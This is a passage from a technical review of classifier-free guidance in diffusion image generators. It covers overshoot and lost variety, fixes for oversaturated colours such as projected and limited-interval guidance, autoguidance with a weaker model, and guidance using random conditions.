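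Replacing CFG with exact sampling from the tilted distribution removes the overshoot and leaves the class probability almost as high. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) compared the two over a range of scales in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, using two Gaussian classes in a plane. At γ = 5, the CFG samples were too narrowly spread and partly lay in regions of low probability. When they matched the two methods on average log class probability, the tilted distribution stayed closer to the original data than the CFG samples did, so CFG distorted the data distribution more than that class probability required.

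### Tilting before noise and after it

The mismatch is general because tilting and adding noise do not commute, as Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues point out in *What does guidance do?* (2024). To draw from the tilted distribution, a sampler would have to tilt the clean data, add noise, and follow the score function of the result. CFG instead adds noise to the original data and tilts afterwards.

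In the worked example at α = 0.25, adding noise to the clean tilted distribution gives a bell curve centred near 0.5. Adding noise first gives the classes N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1), the same pair as in the first contrast, and tilting them then moves the peak to 1.6. CFG follows the score function of this second distribution, so it treats two well-separated classes as though they overlapped.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved a case in which the consequences for variety are exact. All images together follow N(0, 2) and the requested class follows N(0, 1). Both have the same centre, so guidance changes only the spread. They compared a deterministic sampler with a stochastic one, which adds fresh noise at every step. The final variances are

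tilted distribution: 2 / (γ + 1)
stochastic CFG: (2 − 2^(2 − 2γ)) / (2γ − 1)
deterministic CFG: 2^(1 − γ)

| γ | Tilted distribution | Stochastic CFG | Deterministic CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution. At γ = 7.5, deterministic CFG produces samples with about a twentieth of the tilted distribution's variance. Part of the loss of variety therefore comes from the tilted distribution itself, and part comes from the sampler. Adding fresh noise during sampling reduces the sampler's part but doesn't eliminate it. Bradley and Nakkiran also simulated two classes centred at −3 and 3 with exact denoisers, and both samplers shifted the samples away from the class centre.

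They then worked out what stochastic CFG does instead of sampling from the tilted distribution. Their account uses Langevin dynamics, a method that samples from a distribution by repeating one small move: a step along the score function plus a little random noise. After enough repetitions the samples follow the distribution. In the limit of small sampling steps, each step of stochastic CFG is equivalent to two moves:

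1. The predictor takes a deterministic denoising step for the plain conditional distribution.
2. The corrector takes one Langevin step on the noisy distribution, tilted with a scale γ′ = 2γ − 1.

The scale changes because each move supplies half of the total push. With s_c and s_u for the conditional and unconditional score functions,

½ s_c + ½ [ s_u + γ′ (s_c − s_u) ] = s_u + ½ (1 + γ′) (s_c − s_u)

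and the right-hand side is CFG with γ = (1 + γ′)/2. At γ = 7.5, the corrector therefore works with a scale of 14.

One Langevin step at each noise level is too few for the samples to settle into that level's tilted distribution. With enough steps they would settle at every level, and would end up following the clean tilted distribution. In the worked example, that would bring them back to about 2 with the same scorer. Bradley and Nakkiran tried additional Langevin steps in Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model. Image quality tended to improve with more steps, and fit to the prompt with stronger guidance. They offered these images as a check on the theory and used no independent raters. Their equivalence covers only the stochastic sampler, and they leave the more common deterministic one as an open problem.

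This explanation can also be tested on masked discrete diffusion models, which generate sequences of tokens, such as words, by starting with every position masked and filling the positions in. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solved the guided process exactly for sequences of one and two tokens, again without learning errors. With one token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. If the classes share no tokens, guidance changes nothing at any γ ≥ 1. If they overlap, strong guidance leaves only the tokens unique to the requested class, which is the discrete version of the contrast with means at ±0.5.

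With two tokens, CFG no longer matches the tilted distribution. CFG chooses the first token by tilting its marginal probabilities, which already sum over the possible second tokens. The tilted distribution instead tilts the probabilities of whole pairs and then sums over the second token. A one-token sample has no intermediate step, so the order of tilting and summing can't matter. This is consistent with the view that the mismatch arises during the intermediate steps of sampling. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) proposes a modified form of discrete guidance and reports that it is the most robust of the compared methods as guidance gets stronger.

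### To the edge of the class and beyond the data

The strongest case against the usual description of CFG comes from Chidambaram and colleagues. They consider two classes that occupy separate regions with a gap between them. The true probability of the requested class is 1 everywhere in its own region and 0 in the other, so the tilted distribution is the same for every γ ≥ 1. CFG still drives samples to the side of the region farthest from the other class. On clean images, the exact classifier gives every point in the region the same score, so moving to that side does not raise it.

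They proved this for classes on the intervals from a to b and from −b to −a. As w = γ − 1 grows, the samples concentrate near b, and the probability that a sample ends up elsewhere shrinks exponentially in w. For Gaussian classes centred at −1 and 1, which have no edge, the samples move outward without limit, at least in proportion to the square root of w. In their proof, as in the worked example, the push on a sample is 2w + 1 times the unguided push when the sample looks like the wrong class, w + 1 times when it could belong to either class, and about equal to the unguided push once it clearly looks like the right class.

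Classes with edges add a complication. Strong guidance first carries samples past the edge, and only the last part of the path pulls them back. On the way they cross regions where noisy training images almost never occur and a network's errors can be large. Chidambaram and colleagues built an example from uniform classes on [1, 2] and [−2, −1]. They left both denoisers exact except beyond a point R, where they replaced the score functions with −x, the value for pure noise. In that region the guided equation becomes

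dx/dt = x − (w + 1) x + w x = 0

so any sample that enters it stops and never returns to the data. For any average error, however small, a large enough w produces this result with high probability.

This proves that the mechanism exists, though not that it operates at ordinary guidance scales. The proof sets R = ln(w)/32, and R lies beyond the data only when w exceeds e^64, or about 6 × 10^27. The proof also uses the most damaging errors, and a trained network may make different ones. Better evidence for practical scales comes from a network that Chidambaram and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. At high guidance, the average path again swung too far and came back. The digits looked best at γ = 4, the largest scale they tried that produced no clear return swing, though they judged the digits by eye.

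Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, identified another way guidance makes errors matter. Circulating errors like those in Horvat and Pfister's theorem are harmless only when samples follow the density of the score function that contains them. CFG combines the circulating errors of both score functions and applies them to samples that follow neither density, so errors that were harmless in unguided sampling generally distort the result.

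For a class of Gaussian mixtures, Luo and colleagues proved that with deterministic sampling these activated errors eventually outweigh the remaining errors as γ grows. They measured the gap between CFG with learned score functions and CFG with exact ones at the same γ, so the gap does not include the overshoot of exact CFG. Removing the circulating part of each error would prevent the activation. On CIFAR-10, a filter that approximately does this seemed to leave objects more intact under strong guidance, but the comparison was only visual.

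Guidance can magnify learning errors or reduce their effect, depending on where it moves the samples. In another example by Bradley and Nakkiran, a small network learned a class with one dominant cluster and was accurate mainly near that cluster. Unguided samples strayed into regions where the network was inaccurate. At γ = 3, the samples gathered around the dominant cluster, and the learned and exact samplers agreed more closely.

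### Does the distortion fade in high dimension?

An example on a line might mislead, because real images have thousands of colour values. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* that CFG generates the correct class distribution in sufficiently high dimension. They study exact denoisers for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means m and −m whose length grows as √d. Guidance pushes samples towards the right class while they could still end up in either one. The pull of the class itself then takes over, and the effect of the early push disappears long before sampling ends. In their simulations with d = 200, even γ = 21 left the distribution intact. With d = 5, the samples overshot, and their spread along the line between the classes fell from 1.00 to 0.85 at γ = 2.5 and to 0.83 at γ = 21.

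The proof is a serious objection to treating the overshoot as inevitable, but the distortion fades because the classes grow further apart, not because the number of dimensions increases. Pavasovic and colleagues show that guidance acts only along m, so if the class means stayed a fixed distance apart, adding dimensions would change nothing and the problem would reduce to the one on a line. The assumption of growing separation suits distinct classes, such as dogs and aeroplanes, better than similar ones, such as malamutes and huskies.

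The sampler matters as well. Their argument follows a stochastic sampler, whose fresh noise makes samples forget where they were. A deterministic sampler has no such noise. With class means at −M and M, the guided equation of the worked example becomes

dx/d(αM) = 1 + 13 / (1 + exp(2αMx))

The signal level and the separation appear only as the product αM, so moving the classes farther apart makes the push happen earlier but not smaller. From a starting noise of 0, the overshoot is about 2.1 standard deviations at both M = 2 and M = 14, the separation for d = 200. It shrinks only relative to the distance between the classes, consistent with the relative overshoot of order 1/√d that Pavasovic and colleagues derive for finite dimensions. Their conclusion that the class distribution is correct does not hold for this sampler.

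Adding more classes also changes the results. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) finds that in high dimension, samples crowd to the edge only for "surface" classes, those on the outside of the collection. With two classes on a line, both are surface classes. Bradley and Nakkiran saw a similar pattern with three clusters in a row, where deterministic CFG gave lopsided results for the outer two and a symmetric one for the middle. But a middle class can also be distorted, as in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024), where strong guidance combined with finite sampling steps split the middle of three Gaussian classes into two. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, find that distortion can appear in high dimension even with exact denoisers, depending on the number of classes.

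High dimension evidently does not protect real generators. Ho and Salimans's larger images had 49,152 colour values, and FID still deteriorated steeply at high γ. Some assumption of the theory must therefore fail for real images. Pavasovic and colleagues name the assumption of exact denoisers as their main limitation and suspect that the practical benefits of CFG depend on imperfect ones. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that models this simple cannot explain the loss of variety. A class that is a single Gaussian has no separate poses or viewpoints to lose. Pfrommer and colleagues solve a model with several clusters per class in closed form. They also dispute treating the unconditional model as an exact mixture of all the classes, and represent it as one broad Gaussian because real unconditional models produce much poorer images than conditional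 ones.

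## Oversaturated colours and the changes to sampling that remove them

Several changes to sampling prevent the oversaturated colours of high guidance scales without retraining the generator, and most were proposed with an explanation of the cause. They also serve as experiments on the cause, because they change only how the sampler uses the predictions and leave both denoisers, and therefore the implicit classifier, unchanged.

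Much of this work uses Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models that denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

### Clipping and rescaling

Generators that work on pixels often use a scale from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). CFG can push predictions outside this range. At γ = 7.5, for example, an unconditional prediction of 0.6 and a conditional one of 0.8 give 2.1. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's Imagen, attributes the unnatural colours to a mismatch between training and sampling, because the network was trained on images within the range but strong guidance gives it images outside it.

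The simplest remedy, static thresholding, sets every predicted value above 1 to 1 and every value below −1 to −1. Imagen needed this to avoid blank images at large γ, but the results were still oversaturated and lacked detail. Dynamic thresholding chooses a number s at each step so that a fixed percentage of the pixels have absolute values below s. If s is greater than 1, the sampler clips the prediction to the range from −s to s and divides everything by s. With s = 2, predicted values of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Static thresholding would make them 0.5, 1 and 1, losing the difference between the two brightest. Dynamic thresholding gave much more photorealistic images that also fitted their prompts better. But it relies on a fixed range of values, which latents lack.

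Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, proposed a version that also works for latents. It compares the standard deviation of the values in the guided output with that in the conditional output, and shrinks the guided output until they match:

rescaled = guided × std(conditional) / std(guided)

Full rescaling made the images "overly plain", so the method mixes 70% of the rescaled output with 30% of the guided output. If guidance doubles the standard deviation, the mixture reduces it to 1.3 times the conditional value. The example images look less overexposed. FID also improved from 22.96 to 21.66, but that improvement reflects three other changes as well as rescaling.

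Those other changes suggest that overexposure starts when the input is pure noise. Stable Diffusion's training never completely replaced images with noise, so the network could always infer the overall brightness from its input. When Lin and colleagues corrected this, CFG became much more prone to overexposure. From pure noise, the conditional prediction is the average image for the prompt and the unconditional prediction is the average of all images. These averages differ mainly in overall brightness and colour, and CFG multiplies that difference by γ.

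### Adaptive projected guidance

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, separated the part of the difference term that adds contrast from the part that changes the picture. Write D_c and D_u for the conditional and unconditional predictions of the clean image, and Δ for the difference term D_c − D_u. CFG is then

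guided = D_c + (γ − 1) Δ

They split Δ into a part parallel to D_c and a part at right angles to it:

Δ∥ = ( ⟨Δ, D_c⟩ / ⟨D_c, D_c⟩ ) D_c
Δ⊥ = Δ − Δ∥

For an image of two pixels, let D_c = (0.6, 0.8) and D_u = (0.4, 0.7). Then Δ = (0.2, 0.1), Δ∥ = (0.12, 0.16) and Δ⊥ = (0.08, −0.06). At γ = 6, CFG adds five times the difference term:

| Added to D_c | Guided prediction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |
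| 5Δ (CFG) | (1.6, 1.3) | 2.06 |
| 5Δ∥ | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.00 |
| 5Δ⊥ | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.12 |

The parallel part doubles both pixel values, like turning up the contrast. The orthogonal part makes the first pixel brighter than the second, which changes the picture itself. When Sadat and colleagues generated images with only the parallel part, saturation increased and quality barely improved. Using only the orthogonal part improved quality without oversaturation.

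Their full method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), changes the difference term in three ways at each step:

1. Reverse momentum subtracts a fraction of the previous step's update, typically half to three quarters, from the new difference term. At three quarters, a difference term that stayed the same throughout would settle at 57% of its original size.
2. Rescaling shortens the result if it is longer than a chosen limit r. In the example, Δ has a length of 0.22, so a limit of 0.11 would halve it.
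3. Projection multiplies the parallel part by a factor η, normally 0, and keeps the whole orthogonal part.

The sampler then adds γ − 1 times the result to D_c. The projection has to use predictions of the clean image, because projecting onto the predicted noise gave almost the same images as CFG.

The parallel part would exist even if both denoisers were exact. In that case the unconditional prediction is the average of the conditional predictions for all possible prompts, weighted by how probable each prompt is given the noisy image. Averaging pictures cancels out some of their contrast. With E for that weighted average,

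E⟨Δ, D_c⟩ = E‖D_c‖² − ‖D_u‖² = E‖Δ‖² ≥ 0

The parallel part increases contrast on average, although it could reduce contrast for an individual prompt. This effect does not depend on an error in the implicit classifier.

Sadat and colleagues compared APG with CFG at the same guidance scale. The first three models in the table generate ImageNet classes and the last two generate images from text. Each cell gives the CFG result, then the APG result.

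| Model | γ | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 8.65 → 4.94 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.37 → 0.31 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

Saturation here is the average over all pixels on a scale where grey is 0. A grey image would have the lowest value, so lower is not always better, but Sadat and colleagues also found that the colours of 100 APG images were distributed more like those of 100 real photographs. Precision changed by at most 0.03. In Stable Diffusion XL, saturation fell by about a third while recall hardly changed, so removing oversaturation did not restore variety.

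They credit projection with most of the reduction in saturation, because removing it raised saturation more than removing either of the other two changes. But in their EDM2-S results, rescaling and reverse momentum without projection still lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.37, about two thirds of the full reduction. Much of the improvement may therefore come from weaker guidance.

### Guiding only at middle noise levels

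Another fix, proposed in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, is to use CFG only in a middle range of noise levels and plain conditional sampling elsewhere. For Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers judged images by eye and chose γ = 16 at half of the 32 steps. Extending guidance to higher noise levels simplified the composition and oversaturated the colours. Starting it too late gave blander colours and cluttered images. Guidance at low noise levels made little difference.

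On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, the researchers tuned ordinary CFG and limited-interval guidance for the best FID. With EDM2-XXL, CFG reached 1.81 at γ = 1.2, while limited-interval guidance reached 1.40 at γ = 2.0 with only 6 of 32 steps guided. The total extrapolation, measured as γ − 1 summed over the steps, is similar, at 6.4 for CFG and 6 for the limited interval. The comparison is crude because the steps differ in size and effect, but it suggests that timing matters as well as strength. When the researchers varied γ, most of the improvement was in recall, with precision nearly unchanged.

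Very large scales can still oversaturate colours even with a limited interval. Sadat and colleagues tested this repair too, along with CADS, an earlier method for increasing variety, on EDM2-S at γ = 4:

| Method | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 10.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| CFG with CADS | 8.65 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| CFG in a limited interval | 7.49 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| APG | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
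| APG in a limited interval | 5.29 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

CADS recovers a good deal of variety but barely reduces saturation. Limiting APG to an interval improves FID and recall without changing saturation. Oversaturation and lost variety are therefore partly separate problems.

The limited-interval researchers also switched guidance on or off at one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm, so the researchers suspect that the harm builds up over consecutive steps.

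### Slow accumulation and long latents

Song and Lai (2025) also attribute oversaturation largely to accumulation in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*. They separated each prediction into low frequencies, which carry broad areas of colour, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Setting the high frequencies to zero left images oversaturated, which suggests that the low frequencies are responsible. Zeroing the low frequencies reduced the oversaturation in places where they changed least from one step to the next, but not where they changed most, where it sometimes ruined the image. Song and Lai explain that a pixel pushed by +0.1 at every step drifts to an extreme, whereas pushes of +0.3 and −0.2 partly cancel.

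Song and Lai call this accumulation a "possible root cause", and they are right to be cautious. Zeroing a prediction removes the push on those pixels, so less colour would build up there whatever the original cause. Their fix, low-frequency CFG, is also less selective than the explanation suggests. It roughly halves the low-frequency difference term wherever the change is less than one standard deviation above average. They estimate that this covers two thirds of the picture, but it would cover 84% if the changes were normally distributed.

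Low-frequency CFG reduces saturation modestly. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 at γ = 15, saturation was 0.48 with CFG, 0.47 with APG and 0.44 with low-frequency CFG, and FID was 45.35, 34.61 and 33.86 respectively. On SiT, an ImageNet model, recall with low-frequency CFG fell from 0.72 at γ = 3 to 0.60 at γ = 10, where CFG had 0.44. Saturation with low-frequency CFG rose from 0.30 to 0.41 over the same range, so reduced diversity and oversaturation both persist under strong guidance. Song and Lai's figures also show that the saturation measure is rough. Stable Diffusion 2.1 images generated without a prompt averaged 0.37, more than the 0.35 of prompted images at γ = 10.

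*Angle Domain Guidance* attributes the oversaturated colours to the length of the latent, the square root of the sum of its squared values. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average length of the finished latents and the saturation of the images both rose with γ. The paper proposes turning the prediction instead of lengthening it. The sampler measures the angle between D_u and D_c, multiplies it by γ − 1, caps the result at 60° and turns D_c away from D_u by roughly that much. The new prediction can be at most √2 times as long as D_c. In the two-pixel example at γ = 6, the angle is about 7° and the turn about 36°. The result is (0.99, 0.36), which has a length of 1.06 and is close to the (1.0, 0.5) that the orthogonal part gives.

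In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with only 10 network evaluations per image, the FID of CFG rose from 16.9 at γ = 4 to 20.3 at γ = 15. Over that range, the FID of angle domain guidance stayed between 16.6 and 17.1, and that of APG improved to 16.1. The paper nevertheless objects that APG slows the growth in length without stopping it. The two-pixel example supports this, since the orthogonal part alone gives a length of 1.12 at γ = 6 and 1.72 at γ = 15. APG's FID did not worsen, but its CLIP score for fit to the prompt fell slightly, and a preference model rated it lower at γ = 15 than at γ = 10.

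### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these accounts describe the same excess. Broad areas of colour make up much of a prediction's length, so adding contrast, strengthening low frequencies and lengthening the latent are largely the same change. At high noise levels the network can predict little except broad areas of colour, which may be why early guidance does so much harm. Reverse momentum weakens whatever repeats from step to step, and Song and Lai also blame this repetition for the oversaturation.

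The papers disagree about whether excess size is the whole problem. An ablation in *Angle Domain Guidance* suggests that direction matters too. At γ = 8, removing the 60° cap on the angle raised FID from 16.7 to 28.6, even though the √2 limit on length does not depend on that cap, so a prediction of acceptable length can still point in a harmful direction. Resetting the length to a fixed standard made almost no difference in the same tests, whereas Lin and colleagues found that fully restoring the standard deviation made images too plain. These two results may not conflict, because Lin and colleagues rescaled the network's direct output, not its prediction of the clean image. APG also depends on the kind of prediction used, which shows that this choice can matter.

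A more important disagreement is over whether network errors are necessary. The Imagen explanation depends on the network failing on inputs unlike its training data, but the contrast argument above and the overshoot with exact score functions do not. Both mechanisms could operate together, with exact guidance pushing the sample out of range and network errors then making things worse.

### From repair to cause

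The repairs leave any errors in the implicit classifier in place and still reduce oversaturation, so scorer error alone cannot explain the failure.

The scorer's errors may still be part of the explanation for oversaturated colours. A repair can work without correcting those errors, by keeping samples in the region where the scorer is accurate. Dynamic thresholding may do this, since it keeps predictions within the range that the network saw in training. If so, the errors would be necessary for the oversaturation.

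A repair can also hide exploitation by removing its most visible symptom. Converting every image to greyscale would eliminate oversaturation, whatever its cause, but the images could still have simplified compositions or other features that the scorer overrated. APG is much less crude, and its example images also show fewer distortions and more accurate lettering, but the saturation figures alone aren't enough to rule out hidden exploitation.

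Sadat and colleagues also tested APG with exact score functions, on two Gaussian classes in 500 dimensions. CFG overshot the requested class and lost variety, as in the one-dimensional example, and APG corrected both problems. But the two classes have opposite means, so the difference term is almost entirely parallel to the conditional prediction, and removing the parallel part nearly switches guidance off. A lower γ would also have helped, so the test gives little evidence that APG does more than reduce guidance.

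A better test would compare the implicit classifier's scores for CFG and APG images made from the same prompts and starting noise. Li and colleagues' method could estimate these scores. If the oversaturated images scored much higher, the classifier would be rewarding the defect. If the scores were about the same, the defect would be a side effect that the sampler could avoid without lowering the score.

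### The four questions

To a first approximation, CFG and APG both raise the probability that the implicit classifier assigns to the condition, because the orthogonal part of the difference term still points in a direction that increases it. Sadat and colleagues also describe CFG as gradient ascent on ½‖D_c − D_u‖², with D_u held fixed. This description inspired their rescaling step, but it doesn't identify a second scorer, because the gradient of half a squared distance is always the difference between the two points, so any extrapolation fits the description.

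Experiments differ on whether a scorer's number rises as the images get worse. Song and Lai found that raising γ from 5 to 15 increased the CLIP score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 16.48 to 17.55 but worsened FID from 37.56 to 59.30, which fits the pattern of a Goodhart failure in the broad sense. In the short sampling runs of *Angle Domain Guidance*, the CLIP score of CFG images fell from 0.318 at γ = 4 to 0.290 at γ = 15, so the score reflected the damage. Neither experiment measured the implicit classifier, and both used automatic measures instead of human judges.

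A perfect scorer would probably not remove oversaturation, because exact denoisers still produce a difference term that adds contrast on average. It might reduce the oversaturation if network errors make the colours worse once samples leave the range seen in training. None of these studies tested better denoisers with the same sampler, so it is unknown how much network errors contribute.

A different sampler removes much of the oversaturation, but comparing samplers at equal γ is unfair. In the two-pixel example, the orthogonal part raises the implicit classifier's score only a fifth as fast as the full difference term. Comparing how well the images fit the prompt is a better control. Sadat and colleagues found that with APG, classification accuracy on ImageNet changed from 0.97 to 0.96 and the CLIP score of Stable Diffusion stayed at 0.31. These measures are coarse substitutes for the implicit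 classifier's score, but they suggest that oversaturation is mostly an avoidable result of how CFG takes its steps. The loss of variety is harder to avoid, since some of it remains after every repair tested here.

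## Guiding away from a weaker model

The unconditional prediction in CFG is usually less accurate than the conditional one, because the network has to cover every kind of image at once and gets little training on the task. For the ImageNet model EDM2-S at 512 × 512 pixels, FID is 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. Karras and colleagues argue that much of the improvement from CFG comes from this gap in quality. To test this, they compared predictions that differed in quality but not in labels.

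Their method, autoguidance, replaces the unconditional denoiser with a smaller, less trained version of the main one and gives both networks the same label:

guided prediction = weak + γ (strong − weak)

Autoguidance uses the same formula as CFG, but the bracketed difference no longer measures fit to the label. Both networks have the same target, so the difference would be zero if both were exact, whereas CFG's would not. Any effect autoguidance has on an image therefore comes from the networks' errors.

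### Why a worse model helps

Training penalizes a denoiser heavily for treating a real image as nearly impossible, but much more mildly for leaving some probability on images that don't exist. A network of limited size therefore spreads its probability too widely, and some of its samples are broken images from regions it never learned well. Karras and colleagues expect a weaker version of the network to make broadly similar but larger errors in the same places. The step from the weak prediction to the strong one then points roughly towards better images, and going further in that direction corrects some of the remaining error.

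Suppose the strong prediction is off by e and the weak one by 2e. The guided prediction is then off by 2e + γ(e − 2e), or (2 − γ)e. The error is zero at γ = 2 and has the opposite sign at higher scales.

The same thing happens to whole distributions. Let the real images follow N(0, 1), and suppose that the strong model has learned a variance of 1.2 and the weak one 1.44. With deterministic sampling, the guided samples have variance 1.2^(2 − γ):

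| γ | Variance of the samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.69 |

As γ increases, guidance first corrects the distribution and then narrows it too much. The correction also depends on both models erring in the same direction. If the weak model were too narrow instead, with a variance of 0.9, guidance at γ = 2 would raise the variance to 1.6.

Karras and colleagues tested this condition by damaging copies of EDM2-S, either by applying dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, or by adding extra noise to the network's input.

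| Damage (strong copy, weak copy) | FID of strong copy | FID of weak copy | Best guided FID | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (5%, 10%) | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| Input noise (10%, 20%) | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

In both cases, guidance restored the undamaged model's FID of 2.56 at a scale close to 2, the value calculated for a doubled error. Guidance didn't help at any scale when one copy had dropout and the other had noisy input.

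The condition is hard to meet with shortcuts. Karras and colleagues found that artificially damaged copies were useless as guides for an undamaged main model. When the main model itself ran at reduced numerical precision, a copy at even lower precision didn't work either. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes making the weak model by applying dropout to the strong one, on the grounds that the thinned network must share the full network's limitations. The failures Karras and colleagues report are a reason to doubt that this always holds.

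### A branching distribution in two dimensions

The clearest illustration uses points on a plane, with two classes that each form a thin, branching tree. Each tree is built from 1,016 narrow Gaussians, so the true score function can be computed exactly. The strong network has 64 features per layer and was trained for 4,096 iterations, while the weak one has 32 and was trained for 512.

Without guidance, the strong network scatters many points into the empty space between branches. CFG at γ = 4 removes these outliers, but it also pushes points away from the other class and leaves entire branches empty. Autoguidance at γ = 3 removes the outliers and keeps the branches. When Karras and colleagues instead scaled up the score function by 40%, the points clustered in probable regions but left the outer branches empty, so autoguidance's improvement does not come only from concentrating points in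 probable regions.

CFG drops branches in this example even though it follows the gradient of an implicit classifier. Ho and Salimans objected that CFG's difference term need not be the gradient of any function, but here each network outputs the logarithm of a density, which the program differentiates, so both score functions are true gradients. Networks that output the score function directly gave nearly the same results, so circulation, the non-gradient part of a score function, makes little difference here.

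### ImageNet results and variety

On ImageNet, autoguidance gave better FIDs than CFG in every comparison:

| Model | No guidance | CFG | CFG in a limited interval | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | not reported | 1.01 |
| EDM2-S, 512 pixels, no labels | 11.67 | not applicable | not applicable | 3.86 |

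The last row is the most informative because guidance reduces FID by two thirds even though the generator has no labels for an implicit classifier to recognize.

Karras and colleagues chose the settings by a search that computed quality metrics about 30,000 times, so these FIDs were themselves optimized. A version of FID based on DINOv2, a vision network trained without class labels, also supports the conclusion. On EDM2-S, it fell from 68.64 without guidance to 52.32 with CFG and 36.67 with autoguidance.

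Most of autoguidance's benefit comes from undertraining the guiding model. A full-size guiding model with a sixteenth of the training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller one with full training gave 2.13. Limiting autoguidance to middle noise levels reduced its benefit, although the same restriction helps CFG considerably. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) suggests this is because CFG's two predictions vary in substantially different directions at high noise, whereas autoguidance's stay aligned at every noise level.

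Autoguidance also preserves more variety than CFG. In Karras and colleagues' example grids at γ = 4, CFG reduces each class to a few standard pictures, while autoguidance keeps a wide range of compositions. They did not report recall, but Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026) did for another ImageNet model in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*. Autoguidance at γ = 1.4 improved FID from 3.25 to 2.26 while precision and recall stayed at about 0.82 and 0.57, though this is a low guidance scale. *Guidance as Variance Matching* finds that, on a mixture of ten Gaussians, correlated errors between the strong and weak models reproduce the loss of diversity seen when guidance increases.

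The autoguided images at γ = 4 are also excessively saturated, and Razavi and colleagues found that theirs became oversaturated above about γ = 2. In their model, the part of the strong-minus-weak difference that is parallel to the strong prediction makes up 50–60% of the difference's length. When they removed that part, as adaptive projected guidance does for CFG, they could raise the scale to 2.5–3 before the colours degraded. Oversaturation can therefore occur without any comparison between labels, whereas the loss of variety depends much more on that comparison.

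### Guidance with a meaningless condition, or none

Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024) did without a second model in *No Training, No Problem*. Their first method, independent condition guidance, replaces CFG's unconditional prediction with one conditioned on a random label. With DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, it gave an FID of 5.55, against 5.56 for CFG.

They argue that a label chosen independently of the image carries no information about it, so the prediction should equal the unconditional one. But the network cannot know that the label is random. Given the label "teapot", it predicts a teapot. With exact denoisers and a random label c′, the difference term is the gradient of

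log p(c|x) − log p(c′|x)

which is still a classifier's output, though for a choice between two classes. The more surprising result is that random numbers in place of the label worked just as well, with an FID of 5.50. Random numbers name no class at all. The prediction that guidance moves away from evidently doesn't have to be an accurate unconditional one.

Their second method, timestep guidance, leaves the condition alone. A denoiser receives the current noise level as an input, encoded as a list of numbers called the timestep embedding. The sampler runs the network once with the correct embedding and once with a randomly disturbed one, then extrapolates away from the second prediction. Each cell gives the result without guidance, then with it:

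| Model | Condition | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | none | 69.38 → 56.65 | 0.42 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | text | 36.63 → 22.17 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| DiT-XL/2 | none | 48.67 → 29.03 | 0.48 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DiT-XL/2 | class | 15.49 → 6.39 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.65 |

As with CFG, FID improves and then worsens as the scale rises. The class-conditional row is harder to interpret because, as Sadat and colleagues note, such networks typically add the class embedding to the timestep embedding. Disturbing the timestep embedding therefore disturbs the sum, and the second prediction may have a blurred label as well as a wrong noise level. The two unconditional rows avoid this problem and also show large gains in precision. Recall rises in one and falls in the other, so variety can shrink even when no label is involved.

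Timestep guidance is less clearly a form of error correction than autoguidance. The random disturbance averages to zero, so when it is small, its effect resembles added noise. Sadat and colleagues compare this effect to Langevin dynamics.

### A coarse unconditional model

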